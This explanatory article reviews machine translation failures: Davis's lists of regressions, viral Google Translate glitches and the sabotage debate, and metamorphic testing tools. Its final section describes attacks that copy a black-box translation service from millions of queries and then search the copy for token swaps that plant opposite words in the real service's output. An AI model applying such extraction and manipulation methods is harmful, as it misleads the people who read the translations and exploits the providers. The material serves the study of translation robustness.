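Some of these errors could do more harm than others. "Mon voisin est une femme" uses the masculine word for a neighbour who is a woman, but a French reader would notice the mismatch and still understand. The French word "avocat" means both "avocado" and "lawyer", and nobody would believe DeepL's "I'm cutting up a lawyer for lunch". Bing's May 2020 error about Pierre's parents is worse, because the French is fluent and believable. It says that someone misses Pierre's parents, when they are the ones who miss him. Davis recorded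 this output without mentioning that Bing had translated the sentence correctly five months earlier. Bing's error about the flowers could also mislead. The full sentence says that the speaker bought flowers from Mary because she hadn't sold any all day, and Bing changed this to buying flowers for her.

Some of the regressions are debatable. Davis marked DeepL down in July 2021 for switching from the plural "les poissons" to the singular "le poisson" in a sentence about cannery workers who wash fish. French commonly uses the singular for fish as food, so this may not be an error.

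Scoring outputs only as right or wrong also hides changes from one wrong output to another. The correct Spanish for the single French word "Elles", the feminine "they", is "Ellas". DeepL gave "Ellos son" in the 2017 version, then "Ellos", then "Son", then "Ellos" again, and in 2023 "En", which means "in". Its German translation of "Je t'aime." (I love you) contained the phrase twice in August 2018 and three times in June 2019.

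### What one check per date can show

Davis generally reports one output for each sentence, service and date. If the output differs next time, the provider may have replaced the model, but chance variation between requests or a small difference in what Davis typed could also explain the change. In March 2019, for example, a tester who typed the electrician sentence with its full stop would have reported that Google had fixed its translation since August, while one who forgot the full stop would have reported no improvement.

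DeepL's record on "My neighbor is a woman" looks least like chance. It was right in the first three of eight checks and wrong in the last five. If the three right answers had fallen at random, they would all come first in only one of 56 possible arrangements. This somewhat overstates the evidence against chance, because the sentence stands out from dozens of others, and a list that long might contain some pattern of this kind anyway. A new model in the second half of 2019 is still the likeliest explanation. Bing's record is harder to interpret because it changed four times over the same eight checks, which could be due to frequent updates or to output that varied from one request to the next.

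### Progress that the list hides

From June 2019 onwards, Davis introduced each version by saying that the state of the art had "improved steadily". His method of choosing sentences explains much of the apparent conflict between that claim and the table of regressions.

Of the sentences that appear in both August 2018 and June 2019, three went from right to wrong at one service each, and none went from wrong to right. Google began mistranslating the sentences about the woman next door and the regards to her father. Bing had correctly translated the French idiom "Nous sommes lundi" as "It's Monday" in 2018 but gave "We're on Monday" in 2019. Between those dates Google also began translating the electrician sentence correctly, at least with its full stop, but by June Davis had replaced it with a harder one about a plumber. Removing sentences once a service gets them right will make the service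 look worse than it is. It can also hide regressions, since nobody rechecks the removed sentences.

The clearest improvement came with Google's move to neural translation in November 2016, in the middle of Davis's first round of tests. On 15 December he retested 25 sentences that Google had got wrong in September or October. He judged 15 of the new translations correct, though two sounded stilted. "No es bueno dormir mucho", for example, had come out in October as "Not good sleep much" and was now "It is not good to sleep a lot". Nine were still wrong, and he left one without a clear verdict. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the 15 corrections. Some improvement was to be expected because all 25 sentences started as failures, but only one of 21 outputs changed between early summer and August 2017.

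The tests on the verb "work" also got harder. In May 2017 Google mistranslated "The electrician doesn't work on Sundays". By April 2022 it could correctly translate a sentence about a mechanic who came to fix the clock into French, Spanish and German, but not Italian. Marcus and Davis had predicted that such problems would persist as long as the basic method stayed the same, and in 2023 Google still failed on the plural "mechanics".

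In December 2019 Davis reported that the services now correctly translated quite a few of the sentences they had previously gotten wrong, and that only two examples had deteriorated since June. He called their ability to connect distant words "pretty impressive". With a little experimenting he could usually find a variant that they mistranslated, even DeepL, but he had begun to use more German because DeepL's errors in French had become so hard to find.

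Google's translations improved from 2016 to 2023, but every version reversed who misses whom in the French for "Pierre's parents miss him."

### ChatGPT and Bing Chat

The March 2023 version of the list, newly titled *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (Davis, 2023), added two chatbots. Davis tested OpenAI's ChatGPT on 5 March and Microsoft's Bing Chat on 25 March, and presumed that they ran on the large language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. His prompt asked each chatbot to translate "this sentence" into the target language, and always gave the sentence in quotation marks. Quotation marks had changed Google's output for the line from Rilke.

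Bing Chat did well on the verb "work". On 5 March, all five systems then on the list failed on Davis's sentence about mechanics called to fix "the clock and the dishwasher". Bing Chat got it right three weeks later.

Both chatbots also correctly translated "like" as a verb in "I've been interviewing a lot of people, and people like Biden". Google, Bing, Systran and DeepL all translated it as "such as", which leaves the French sentence without an ending. Davis then tried "People like the Bidens, and the Obamas were even more popular than the Bidens". This time the chatbots made that mistake and DeepL translated "like" as a verb. But DeepL got the surnames wrong, since they don't take a plural "s" in French, and no system translated the whole sentence correctly.

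Bing Chat added short explanations to its translations, and in one explanation it described the English original as being "in French". An ordinary translation service can't make this kind of error because it returns only the translation.

Davis counted 14 wrong answers out of 20 for Google, 13 each for DeepL and ChatGPT, 12 for Bing, and 9 out of 17 for Systran, which he could not test on every item. He listed 10 for Bing Chat. These totals are not a reliable ranking of the systems. On 5 March, Davis had chosen sentences that ChatGPT or DeepL got wrong, and particularly simple ones that any of the programs got wrong. Bing Chat came after that selection, so the list was biased against the other systems in a way it was not against Bing Chat. Many of the sentences had also been on the public web for years alongside the right answers, and either chatbot could have been trained on them.

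## Failures that users reported, from 2014 to 2021

Davis deliberately looked for sentences that translation services got wrong, but most users who report an error find it by accident and post a screenshot. Four such reports about Google Translate drew wide attention between 2014 and 2021, and each time other people tried variants of the source text.

### "Lorem ipsum" in 2014

A researcher known as Kraeh3n was proofreading a document that contained "lorem ipsum", a scrambled, meaningless passage of Cicero that designers use as filler text. When she typed its first letters into Google Translate, she got the English output "China". She and Michael Shoukry, of the security firm FireEye, then tried other versions of the text.

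Krebs on Security (2014), the blog of the journalist Brian Krebs, published machine translations of several variants of "lorem ipsum". "Lorem Ipsum" became "NATO", "ipsum lorem" became "The Internet", and "Ipsum Lorem" became "The Company". The input "lorem ipsum ipsum ipsum Lorem" became "China is very very sexy".

Krebs joined the testing in August 2014. The outputs had been changing slightly from day to day for weeks. Just before midnight on 16 August, Google Translate began leaving "lorem" untranslated.

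Google let users suggest better translations, and Kraeh3n suspected that someone had used this feature to communicate secretly, by attaching hidden meanings to a text nobody would normally translate. Shoukry took the possibility seriously enough to ask contacts in US intelligence whether publishing the findings might do harm, and none objected.

A Google spokesman told Krebs that the system had matched the placeholder text with unrelated English text. Google gathered much of its parallel text from the web. If a site had a finished English page and a second-language page still full of "lorem ipsum", a program could easily treat them as translations of each other. One of Krebs's readers, who worked in machine translation, said that "lorem ipsum" probably had millions of possible English matches, all with tiny probabilities. The top match would be only slightly more likely than the others, so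 a capital letter or a small update to the data could change the translation.

Tests in the other direction, from English to Latin, support Google's account. Shoukry found that "China" became "Lorem ipsum dolor", and one of Krebs's readers got "Lorem ipsum" from "placeholder". A commenter on *Lorem China*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, tried "welcome" after seeing a church sign that greeted visitors in some 70 languages, with "Lorem ipsum" as the Latin. The commenter reported that "Welcome" became "Lorem ipsum dolor sit", while "welcome" became the real Latin word "gratus". One would expect a capitalised "Welcome" at the top of a web page, and it would be an unlikely choice for a secret code.

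These changes are not flips as defined earlier, because the source had no meaning to preserve.

### Religious prophecies in 2018

By 2018 Google had replaced its statistical system with a neural one, and meaningless input produced longer and more fluent output. Motherboard, a technology site, reported that typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori into English produced a warning that began "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve". The warning also mentioned "the end times and Jesus' return". The Independent reported that the word was typed 18 times.

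The output also changed with the number of times a word was repeated. 9to5Google's *Google's neural networks are translating gibberish into vaguely coherent passages* listed three results for the word "ag". Ten repetitions gave "And its length was one hundred bits at one end", 21 gave a passage about the size of the tribe of "the sons of Gershon", and 25 gave one about the name of the Lord in Hebrew. Motherboard found similar details in the Old Testament, where Exodus 27:18 mentions a hundred cubits and Numbers 3:18 names the sons of Gershon. Motherboard reported the source language as Somali, but 9to5Google reported it as Irish.

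People on Twitter blamed the translations on ghosts and demons, and some Reddit users thought the text came from private messages. Justin Burr, a Google spokesman, denied that the system used private messages and said that nonsense input produced nonsense output. He declined to say whether the training data included religious texts. After Motherboard sent Google one of the examples, that translation disappeared from the service.

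The wider problem of hallucinated translations lasted longer. Readers of Language Log's *More Google Translate hallucinations on YouTube* (2018) were already discussing them in early June, and The Next Web's *Google Translate glitch predicts the second coming of Christ* (2018) covered Motherboard's findings on 21 July.

Two specialists offered Motherboard explanations. Alexander Rush, then at Harvard, said that a neural system learns to produce something that looks like human language "at all costs". Unfamiliar input can therefore lead to fluent output with no basis in the source, known as a hallucination. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies pointed out that the strangest results came from Somali, Hawaiian and Maori, which have relatively little translated text. If Google had used the Bible to fill the gap, he said, the system might be reproducing parts of it.

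Macduff Hughes, the head of Google Translate, largely confirmed this in The Verge's *Google's head of translation on fighting bias in language* in January 2019. He said that when a system receives gibberish, it typically outputs something common on the target-language side of its training data. For some languages, the first translated material Google found was the Bible. Hughes said that if the data had consisted of legal documents, the output would have been legalese.

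The target language in the reported cases was English, which has plenty of secular text. The explanation therefore makes sense only if it refers to the English half of the parallel text for each language pair, such as Maori and English. That is plausible, since Hutchinson (2024) observes in *Modeling the Sacred*, a Google Research paper, that researchers often turn to religious translations when other data is scarce. But the Bible alone cannot account for the mention of the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of nuclear danger that dates from 1947, so the training text probably contained modern religious writing too.

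Hughes said Google was working on the general problem, so that nonsensical input would no longer produce sensible-looking output.

### "Sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" in 2019

In June 2019, protesters in Hong Kong clashed with police over a bill that would allow extradition to mainland China. On 14 June, users noticed that Google translated "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" into Chinese with "happy" in place of "sad".

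The news agency AFP entered the sentence that morning and got the same error, according to its report in Hong Kong Free Press (2019). Some other combinations of countries or territories also produced the error, though the report does not name them. An hour later, AFP saw a correct translation.

Jimmy Lin 6360 (2019) began a thread on Google's help forum, *Is Google a mouth piece for China?*, with a similar sentence. A week later, another user posted tests from the morning of the failure. Google translated "so sad to see … becomes China" wrongly with Hong Kong or Tibet in the gap, but correctly with the United States. The translation was also right when England replaced China. This user thought the problem had lasted about three hours, which is compatible with AFP's figure because AFP's hour began only when it ran its own test.

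Google's public search liaison, Danny Sullivan, said the company was looking into how the mistake had happened, according to the Jersey Evening Post. The company said in a statement that automatic systems can make "unintentional mistakes like translating a negative to a positive". In the forum, a Google employee recommended a reply that contained the same wording and described the issue as fixed.

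One forum user asked whether Google had always mistranslated the sentence and whether outsiders had caused the error. A volunteer replied that Google does not disclose details of its algorithms or how it fixes them. On 18 June, US senator Josh Hawley wrote to Google's chief executive about possible negligence and the risk of manipulation by Beijing. His letter, published as *Sen. Hawley Sends Letter to Google CEO Regarding Chinese Translation “Mistake”* (2019), contained no evidence about the cause.

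Google's statement gives no cause either. Its opening words, about "patterns from millions of existing translations", appear almost unchanged in an apology for an offensive example phrase in an Arabic entry. MultiLingual's *Following outcry, Google Translate removes offensive example phrase for Arabic entry* quotes that apology.

### "China breaks promise" in 2021

In January 2021, a screenshot circulated in which Google translated "China breaks promise" into Chinese as "China keeps its promise". Language Log's *Google Translate Sabotage, part 2* (2021) reproduced the screenshot and suggested that someone must have sabotaged the service. Baidu, a Chinese competitor, translated the sentence correctly. An update soon reported that Google had corrected its translation, but the post contains no statement from the company.

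Readers of the blog began trying variants. On 17 January, one found that "China breaks a promise" and "China breaks its promise" still came out reversed. The next day another tried five wordings with different subjects:

| Wording | China | America | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| "breaks promise" | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "breaks promises" | Reversed | Reversed | Correct |
| "breaks its promise" | Reversed | Reversed | Correct |
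| "breaks a promise" | Reversed | Correct | Correct |
| "breaks another promise" | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The same reader reported three reversals out of five for Russia. A third reader ran tests about two days before the correction seemed complete. The Chinese translation of "Panda breaks promise" meant that the panda kept its promise, and the same reversal occurred with Xi Jinping and with Tsai Ing-wen, then president of Taiwan. The translations for bald eagles and Donald Trump kept the original meaning.

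Google initially translated both "China breaks promise" and "China breaks a promise" into Chinese with the opposite meaning. It later corrected only the first translation, so adding "a" to the English sentence then reversed the meaning of the Chinese.

### Sabotage or ordinary error

Users could influence Google's translations. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Translate Asks You to "Suggest a Better Translation"* (2007) described a box for suggesting better translations, and Google said it used the suggestions to improve the service. eWeek's *Google Asks Language Lovers to Help Refine Translate Services* reported that Google later opened a Translate Community for native speakers. A saboteur could have submitted false translations from many accounts and hoped that they would pass Google's review.

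A volunteer on the Google forum thought the Hong Kong case was sabotage. He did not read Chinese and had no access to the suggestions, but he found that the sentence was translated correctly into Arabic, Urdu, Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. This is weak evidence for sabotage, since an ordinary error can also affect only one language.

Suggestions may not have had so much power. Rush told Motherboard that Google's quality filters would probably catch this kind of manipulation. Slator's *Google Translate Shuts Down Contribute* quotes a former Google Translate engineer as saying that translation had so far "failed to use human feedback". Neither statement rules out manipulation, because a system can make poor use of feedback in general and still accept a few malicious entries.

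It is more informative to test the same wording with subjects that a saboteur would have no reason to choose. Users did this in 2012, when Google's Chinese translation of "Taiwan is not a part of China" left out the "not". *Google seems to be lost in translation, some netizens say* (Wang and Chung, 2012) reports that the "not" was also missing when users replaced Taiwan with the US or South Korea. The sentence about Taiwan was translated correctly when users replaced "China" with "the People's Republic of China". A campaign to promote Beijing's claim to Taiwan would have had little reason to alter a sentence about South Korea, so the statistical system evidently had trouble with the whole sentence pattern.

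The 2021 tests also make sabotage less likely. A supporter of Beijing might want a translation in which China keeps its promises, but would have little reason to want one in which America, a panda or Tsai Ing-wen does. The tests don't rule sabotage out, because a neural network applies what it learns from one sentence to similar ones, so false translations about China might have affected sentences about America.

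In August 2020, a Twitter user found that Google translated "Down with the Communists" into a Chinese phrase about living with the Communist Party. Most of the commenters whom Taiwan News (2020) described blamed crowdsourced suggestions. But when the outlet tried "Down with the 50-cent Party", a nickname for paid pro-Beijing commenters, the output was about a social gathering with 50 cents. That mistake favours no political side, which suggests that the system simply misread the English.

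The place names in the Hong Kong case are harder to interpret. The errors occurred for Hong Kong and Tibet but not for the United States, as one would expect from a political campaign, but ordinary training data could also produce this pattern. The linguist Mark Liberman, commenting on Language Log's *Google Translate sabotage* (2019), suspected that the system had favoured a sequence of words common in Chinese over the meaning of the English. Chinese texts about Hong Kong or Tibet as part of China may well express happiness far more often than sadness, and few texts describe the United States becoming part of China.

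Google has published none of the evidence that could settle the question. Its records would show whether anyone had suggested "happy" for "sad" before 14 June 2019, from how many accounts, and whether the suggestions had reached the training data. Google could then train the same model without them and see whether the error remained. Saved outputs from the preceding weeks would also help, because an error that appeared before the suspicious suggestions could not have come from them.

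Ordinary error is the better explanation for the 2021 case on the available evidence, and probably for the 2019 case too, though that is less certain. The reported errors show a pro-Beijing pattern partly because people who suspect bias towards China test sentences about China, and because a mistranslation that says America keeps its promises attracts no outrage.

Google has since turned off the Contribute feature, which let users submit translations, saying that its systems had improved enough to make it unnecessary (Google, 2024). Users can still rate translations and suggest edits, according to Google's *Submit Translate feedback*.

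### Fixes to single sentences

The Hong Kong correction appeared within hours. Training a large neural translation model usually takes days, so Google probably either replaced the output for particular sentences or went back to an earlier model. A commenter on Language Log guessed that Google had added a check for the exact phrase. On 21 June, a week after the fix, the forum user found that "so unhappy" and "so upset" still produced the wrong meaning, which fits that guess better than a return to a working model.

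The corrected sentence still contained an error. On the afternoon of 14 June, a reader of Language Log got a Chinese translation that expressed regret but began with "所以", which means "therefore". Google had translated the "So" in "So sad" as "therefore" instead of "very". Adding "I'm" to the start of the sentence fixed the error.

Google's fix for "lorem ipsum" was also incomplete. Four days after Google changed how it handled "lorem", Language Log showed that other fragments of the passage still gave strange results and that translating from English into Latin still produced the placeholder text.

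A report that several people reproduce is good evidence that the service gave a certain output on a certain day. It doesn't show how often such errors happen, because users post the failures and nobody counts the correct translations. The table of broken promises has five reversals in 15 attempts, but the reader chose those 15 because a very similar sentence had just failed.

Checking a fix means retrying both the sentence that caused the complaint and its variants. Late on 18 January 2021, the reader who had tested the panda example wrote that the "breaks promise" problem seemed to be fixed, but he did not say which wordings he had retried.

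## Automated testing for inconsistent translations

Davis and the users who tested Google's political mistranslations changed sentences by hand, a few at a time, and judged every translation themselves. Software engineers have written programs that generate thousands of variants and flag suspicious translations for people to check.

The programs use metamorphic testing, a technique from the 1990s for software whose right answer the tester doesn't know, so they don't need a correct translation for comparison. A programmer who doesn't know the sine of 50 degrees can still check that a calculator gives the same sine for 50 and 130 degrees. If the two values differ, at least one is wrong. To test a translation service, the programs change the source text in a known way and check whether the output changes as it should.

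Most of these tests replace one word with another, which changes the meaning of the source. They check for unwanted changes in the rest of the translation, like the error that appeared when Davis changed "mechanic" to "mechanics". Such errors aren't flips in the strict sense.

### One test, step by step

He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, replace one word and check whether the translation keeps its grammatical structure. The test has four steps:

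1. The program hides one noun or adjective in an English sentence. BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words, suggests replacements, and the program keeps those that are the same part of speech.
2. The program sends the original sentence and its variants to the translation service.
3. A parser, which is software that identifies grammatical relations such as the subject of a verb, analyses each translation.
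4. The program counts the relations of each type in two translations and adds up the differences. If the total exceeds a threshold, it reports the pair.

If the first translation has a₁ relations of type 1 and the second has b₁, and so on for n types, the distance between them is:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

Google correctly translated one example, "I live on campus with smart people", into Chinese, and did so again with "cute" in place of "smart". With "tall", however, the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall." The table shows the distance between the "smart" and "tall" translations, calculated from their English meanings and simplified grammatical labels. Using the Chinese sentences would give somewhat different numbers.

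| Relation | "I live on campus with smart people" | "I live on campus, I am tall" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Preposition | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Noun after a preposition | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Adjective attached to a noun | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Linking verb | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Additional clause | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Comma | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 7 |

The researchers' usual threshold was 4, so the program would report this pair. The distance between the "smart" and "cute" translations is zero.

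Researchers tested Google's and Microsoft's translation systems on 200 English sentences from CNN articles about politics and business, translated into Chinese. Their program reported 92 cases of inconsistent translation for Google, and the researchers found a translation error in 64 of them. For Microsoft, it reported 100 cases, and they confirmed errors in 70. Raising the threshold for reporting a case to 15 increased the confirmed share for Microsoft to 86%, but the program then reported fewer cases.

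A confirmed report means that at least one of the translations is wrong, and it may be the translation of the original sentence. In the Google reports, the researchers found 55 errors in translations of the original news sentences and another 79 that appeared only in translations of the variants. For example, Google correctly translated "they remain bastions of privilege" into Chinese, but when "prisoners" replaced "bastions", the translation meant "prisoners' privilege".

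### Other ways to test without a correct translation

In *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation* (2019), Sun, Zhang and colleagues compare the wording of translations instead of their grammar. Their program, TransRepair, replaces a noun, adjective or number in a sentence with a word that occurs in similar contexts, such as "girls" for "boys". It finds the stretches where the two translations differ, deletes them one at a time and keeps the highest resulting similarity score. This should prevent the replaced word from counting as an inconsistency.

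In July 2019, Google translated "Men do good research in computer science" into a Chinese sentence meaning that men do very good research. Changing "Men" to "Women" produced a translation meaning that women do a lot of research.

Sun and Zhang's team generated 4,692 variants from 1,323 English news sentences. Two of the researchers then compared Google's Chinese translations of 298 variants with its translations of the original sentences, and judged 107 of the pairs, or 36%, to be inconsistent. These include changes of tone and cases where Google used different Chinese characters for the same name, so the figure is not an error rate.

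Gupta, He and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance*, look for translations that stay the same when they should change. Their program replaces a word with one of a different meaning, or removes a word or phrase, and reports the original and altered sentences if their translations are identical. For example, "The South has emerged as a hub of new auto manufacturing" and "The South has died as a hub of new auto manufacturing" had the same Chinese translation, meaning that the South had become a hub.

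The last of the main methods translates a phrase twice, once alone and once inside a longer text. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (He, Meister and Su, 2020) uses noun phrases because they should mean the same in both places. Its program, Purity, counts the Chinese characters that appear in the translation of the phrase alone but not in the translation of the longer text. Microsoft's translator rendered "a movie based on Bad Blood" correctly by itself, but its Chinese translation of "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" meant "Holmes' blood becomes bad based on a movie".

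The table compares the methods and the results their inventors reported.

| Method | Change to the source | Condition for passing | Confirmed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-invariant testing | Replaces a noun or adjective | Similar grammatical structure | Google 64 of 92, Microsoft 70 of 100 |
| TransRepair | Replaces a noun, adjective or number | Similar wording elsewhere in the sentence | Google 91 of 113 in the hand-checked sample |
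| Pathological invariance, by replacement | Replaces a word with one of a different meaning | Different translations | 452 of 799 for Google and Microsoft together |
| Referential transparency | Puts a noun phrase in a longer text | Similar translation of the phrase | Google 154 of 194, Microsoft 177 of 226 |

The TransRepair figures count confirmed inconsistencies, while the others count pairs with at least one translation error. The pathological invariance results combine translations into Chinese and Hindi, although the method's accuracy varied widely. It found 182 real errors in 303 reports on Google's Chinese translations, but only 3 in 27 reports on Microsoft's Hindi translations.

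The 2020 study of referential transparency made a fairer comparison by running three methods on the same 200 CNN sentences. For Google and Microsoft together, the researchers confirmed 79% of the reports from Purity, 66% from structure-invariant testing and 63% from TransRepair. However, they had invented two of the three methods and had to rebuild TransRepair from its published description because its code was not public.

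The three methods mostly found different errors. Purity alone found 207 mistranslations, structure-invariant testing alone found 155, and TransRepair alone found 88. Only 14 were found by all three. The number of errors a study finds therefore depends heavily on its method, and the combined total is a minimum of the true number.

Later papers changed sentences in other ways. In *Automated Testing for Machine Translation via Constituency Invariance* (2021), Ji, Feng and colleagues derived several new sentences from each of 600 simple ones and checked whether the translations kept a similar structure. They reported 2,212 errors for Microsoft, 1,910 for Google and 1,590 for the Chinese service Youdao, with a precision of around 77%. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) describes a method that cuts branches from a sentence's grammatical tree.

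### False alarms

Many false alarms come from replacements that change more than intended. A word can fit the grammar and still spoil the sense or break an idiom. In one structure-invariant test, BERT turned "on the way" into "on the fact", which needs a different Chinese translation. TransRepair replaced "kind" with "sort" in "He was a kind spirit with a big heart", because the two words are similar when "kind" means "type".

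A sentence can also have several correct translations. Purity reported one pair because Microsoft had used two different but correct Chinese words for "parts" in "other parts of the world". Such choices caused most of its false alarms. Allowing up to two missing characters removed nearly all of the false alarms, and the researchers then confirmed 115 of 122 reports, but Purity had found 331 faulty pairs without this allowance.

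Grammatical gender would cause more false reports in languages such as French. The sentences "The green table is heavy" and "The green desk is heavy" differ by one word in English. Their French translations, "La table verte est lourde" and "Le bureau vert est lourd", share only "est". Both are correct, but a program that compared the wording would probably report them. Chinese doesn't have this kind of agreement, so the published shares of confirmed reports may be too high for languages that do.

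Parsers also make mistakes. One wrongly identified "foreign makers thanks" as a noun phrase in a sentence that said "foreign makers thanks to lower manufacturing costs". When translated alone, the phrase became an expression of thanks to the manufacturers.

Sometimes the translation service corrects a faulty test sentence. Gupta and He's program removed "months" from "Three months later, Holmes was indicted", but the Chinese translation still included "three months later". The program reported an error because the translation had not changed, although the service had correctly restored the missing word.

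### Errors the tests miss

A test that checks for differences between two translations will miss an error that appears in both. One of the CNN sentences said the situation at the southern border "is now a near system wide meltdown". The Hindi translation said it was now "a nearby system", and replacing "meltdown" with "development" produced exactly the same Hindi. The test for pathological invariance caught this error because it checks for unchanged translations. It found 213 mistranslations in Google's Chinese output, of which the two word-replacement tests had found only 18.

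The program can also miss a reversed meaning when the change in structure is too small to exceed the threshold. If one translation is "The tenant did not pay" and the other is "The tenant did pay", the structural distance may be only 1, because they differ by a single grammatical relation. With a threshold of 4, the program would not report the difference. Jwalapuram's cut-off of 75 had a similar weakness.

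Using its main measure, TransRepair missed 16 of the 107 inconsistent pairs in a hand-checked sample of Google's translations. Some misses involved a single Chinese character that changed the meaning or tone, such as an extra word for "but".

Two later approaches address these weaknesses more directly. *SemMT* (2020) checks whether a translation preserves the meaning of the source, especially logical relations and quantifiers such as "all" and "some". *Towards General Error Diagnosis via Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation* (2023) adds a quality check to the comparison. A service passes only if its translation of the original sentence scores above one threshold and the difference between the two translations stays below another. This would catch two equally bad translations, but measuring quality requires a human translation of the original sentence, which metamorphic testing was meant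 to avoid.

Because of these limits, a clean result shows only that the program found no violation of its own rule in the sentences it tested. The main studies used ordinary news sentences and small edits to them, so they provide little evidence about how a service handles text designed to fool it.

### Attempts at automatic repair

TransRepair also tries to correct the inconsistent translations it finds. To repair a translation without access to the model, it sends up to 16 variants of the sentence to the service. It then chooses the translation that most resembles the others and puts the original word back. In one successful repair, the program restored "IS" in a Chinese headline where "IS supporters" had become "my supporters".

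By its main measure, this method repaired 493 of the 1,708 inconsistencies that the program had found in Google's translations. In the smaller sample, the program had changed 39 of the 113 pairs it had reported. Two of the researchers inspected these repairs and found that consistency had improved in 33.

Quality improved much less. For the original sentences in those 39 pairs, 10 translations got better, 6 got worse and 23 were about as good as before. Someone using the program to repair their own text would therefore have gained little on average. Sun and colleagues explain that the program occasionally trades some quality for consistency.

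A provider can also train its model further on corrected translations. "Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation" reports that its test found 105 mistranslated sentences in the researchers' own model, which translated all 105 correctly after further training on hand-corrected versions. In "Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency", the same approach fixed 40 of 42 errors in a larger model. Average quality on other text stayed about the same or rose slightly in both experiments.

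But both experiments tested the model on the same sentences used for its further training. A model could learn those answers and still fail on close variants, as Google's service did when it corrected "China breaks promise" but not "China breaks a promise". A stronger experiment would have trained the model on some of the errors and tested it on new variants of the same sentences.

More training data of the same kind may not make translations more consistent. Sun and Zhang's team trained their own translation model on different shares of their data, from 10% to all of it. Increasing the share from 70% to 100% did not clearly reduce inconsistency.

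### Whether the older results still apply

The error counts from 2019 to 2021 no longer describe today's services. Google and Microsoft were already updating their models during the research. When He and colleagues reran structure-invariant testing on the same 200 sentences, the confirmed errors changed from 64 of 92 reports to 67 of 103 for Google, and from 70 of 100 to 68 of 102 for Microsoft. They attribute the difference in precision to the providers' updates, but they had also readjusted their program's settings, so the updates may not explain all of it.

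Ji and Feng's team sent its findings to the providers. By the time the team submitted its paper, Microsoft had fixed 32.0% of the reported errors, Google 15.4% and Youdao 14.3%. It is unclear how much the reports contributed, because ordinary model updates could have removed some of the same errors, and the published summary does not compare reported errors with unreported ones.

Since then, Google has introduced Gemini for some translations and DeepL has withdrawn its older model. The wider field has also moved toward large language models. *A comparison of translation performance between DeepL and Supertext* (2025) reports that most of the 28 systems entered in a major translation competition in 2024 used them. It adds that many of these models can process thousands of words at once, whereas older systems usually translated isolated sentences or paragraphs. The main metamorphic tests also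 used isolated sentences, so they would miss an inconsistency that depends on an earlier paragraph.

Large language models also make different mistakes. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) found that some of these models returned text in the wrong language, repeated phrases or left the English untranslated. Of the models tested, GemmaX2 had the best estimated translation quality but failed a language check on more than 70% of its translations into Japanese, Czech and Turkish. If a model returns two nearly identical English sentences untranslated, a test that only compares the outputs will find them consistent. Testers should first run a program that identifies the output language, which would catch this.

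Chance variation also matters more. In the structure-invariant tests, the researchers translated each sentence once, which was enough to find errors but not to show that the replaced word had caused them.

Engineers have begun to adapt metamorphic testing to large language models in general. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys this work, including the use of language models to write the tests. A tool released with *LLMORPH* (2026) implements 36 of the 191 rules its developers had collected for testing language models on text tasks. The developers call this kind of testing "unexpectedly underexplored".

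## Attacks that use tiny or invisible changes

Metamorphic tests measure how many ordinary edits to news sentences cause translation errors. An attacker can instead search for the edit that does the most damage to a translation. To use it, they need some control over the source text, for example by writing a message or web page that other people will translate.

A translation service returns only the finished translation, without the probabilities of alternative words, which makes the search for harmful edits slow. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, avoided this problem by training a copy of each service and searching for such edits on the copy.

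### Copying a service from its outputs

The researchers sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and trained a copy of each system on the German translations it returned. On a standard news test, the copy of Google scored 31.5 BLEU and Google itself scored 32.0. The copies of Bing and Systran came equally close. For Nepali into English, the copy of Google scored 22.0 and Google scored 22.1.

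Wallace and colleagues estimate that the German data would have cost $12,803 at Google's official price, or $6,000 with a Microsoft subscription. Collecting it through a service's free web page, using cheap rented computers, might have cost as little as $10. The $10 estimate leaves out the cost of training the copy and depends on the service allowing millions of free requests, though many of the free pages had no limit.

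The attacker can see everything inside the copy, including how a small change to any input token would affect the probability of a chosen wrong word. Let L be a number that falls as the wrong word becomes more likely. If e is the list of numbers that represents a token, e′ the list for a possible replacement, and g the gradient (how L responds to small changes in e), then:

L after the swap ≈ L before the swap + (e′ − e) · g

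This lets a program rank every possible replacement without running the model on each one. Because the formula is only an approximation, the program then tries the 50 most promising replacements at each position and keeps the best. It repeats this until the wrong word appears, then sends the altered sentence to the real service.

### How often the attacks transferred

In one experiment, the program took 200 English sentences and tried to replace a German word in each translation with its opposite.

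| Measure | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences where the attack worked on the copy | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Source tokens changed in those sentences | 10.1% | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| Successful attacks that also worked on the service | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |

The last row counts only attacks that had already worked on the copy. Across all 200 sentences, the attacks succeeded about 19% of the time on Google, 10% on Bing and 18% on Systran.

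The researchers counted an attack as successful when the opposite word appeared in the output. The program could change the meaning of the source, as long as it didn't insert the opposite word or a synonym of it, so the new German word may sometimes have been a fair translation of the altered English. The success rates therefore aren't rates of flips as defined earlier.

The attacks transfer because the copy learns to give the same output as the service for the same source. It therefore reproduces many of the service's mistakes, and where the service scores one word only slightly above another, the copy may too. Some attacks would transfer even without copying, because models that learn the same task from similar text share some weaknesses. When Wallace and colleagues ran attacks on a model trained on public parallel text instead of Google's output, 8.8% transferred to Google, about half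 the rate for the copy.

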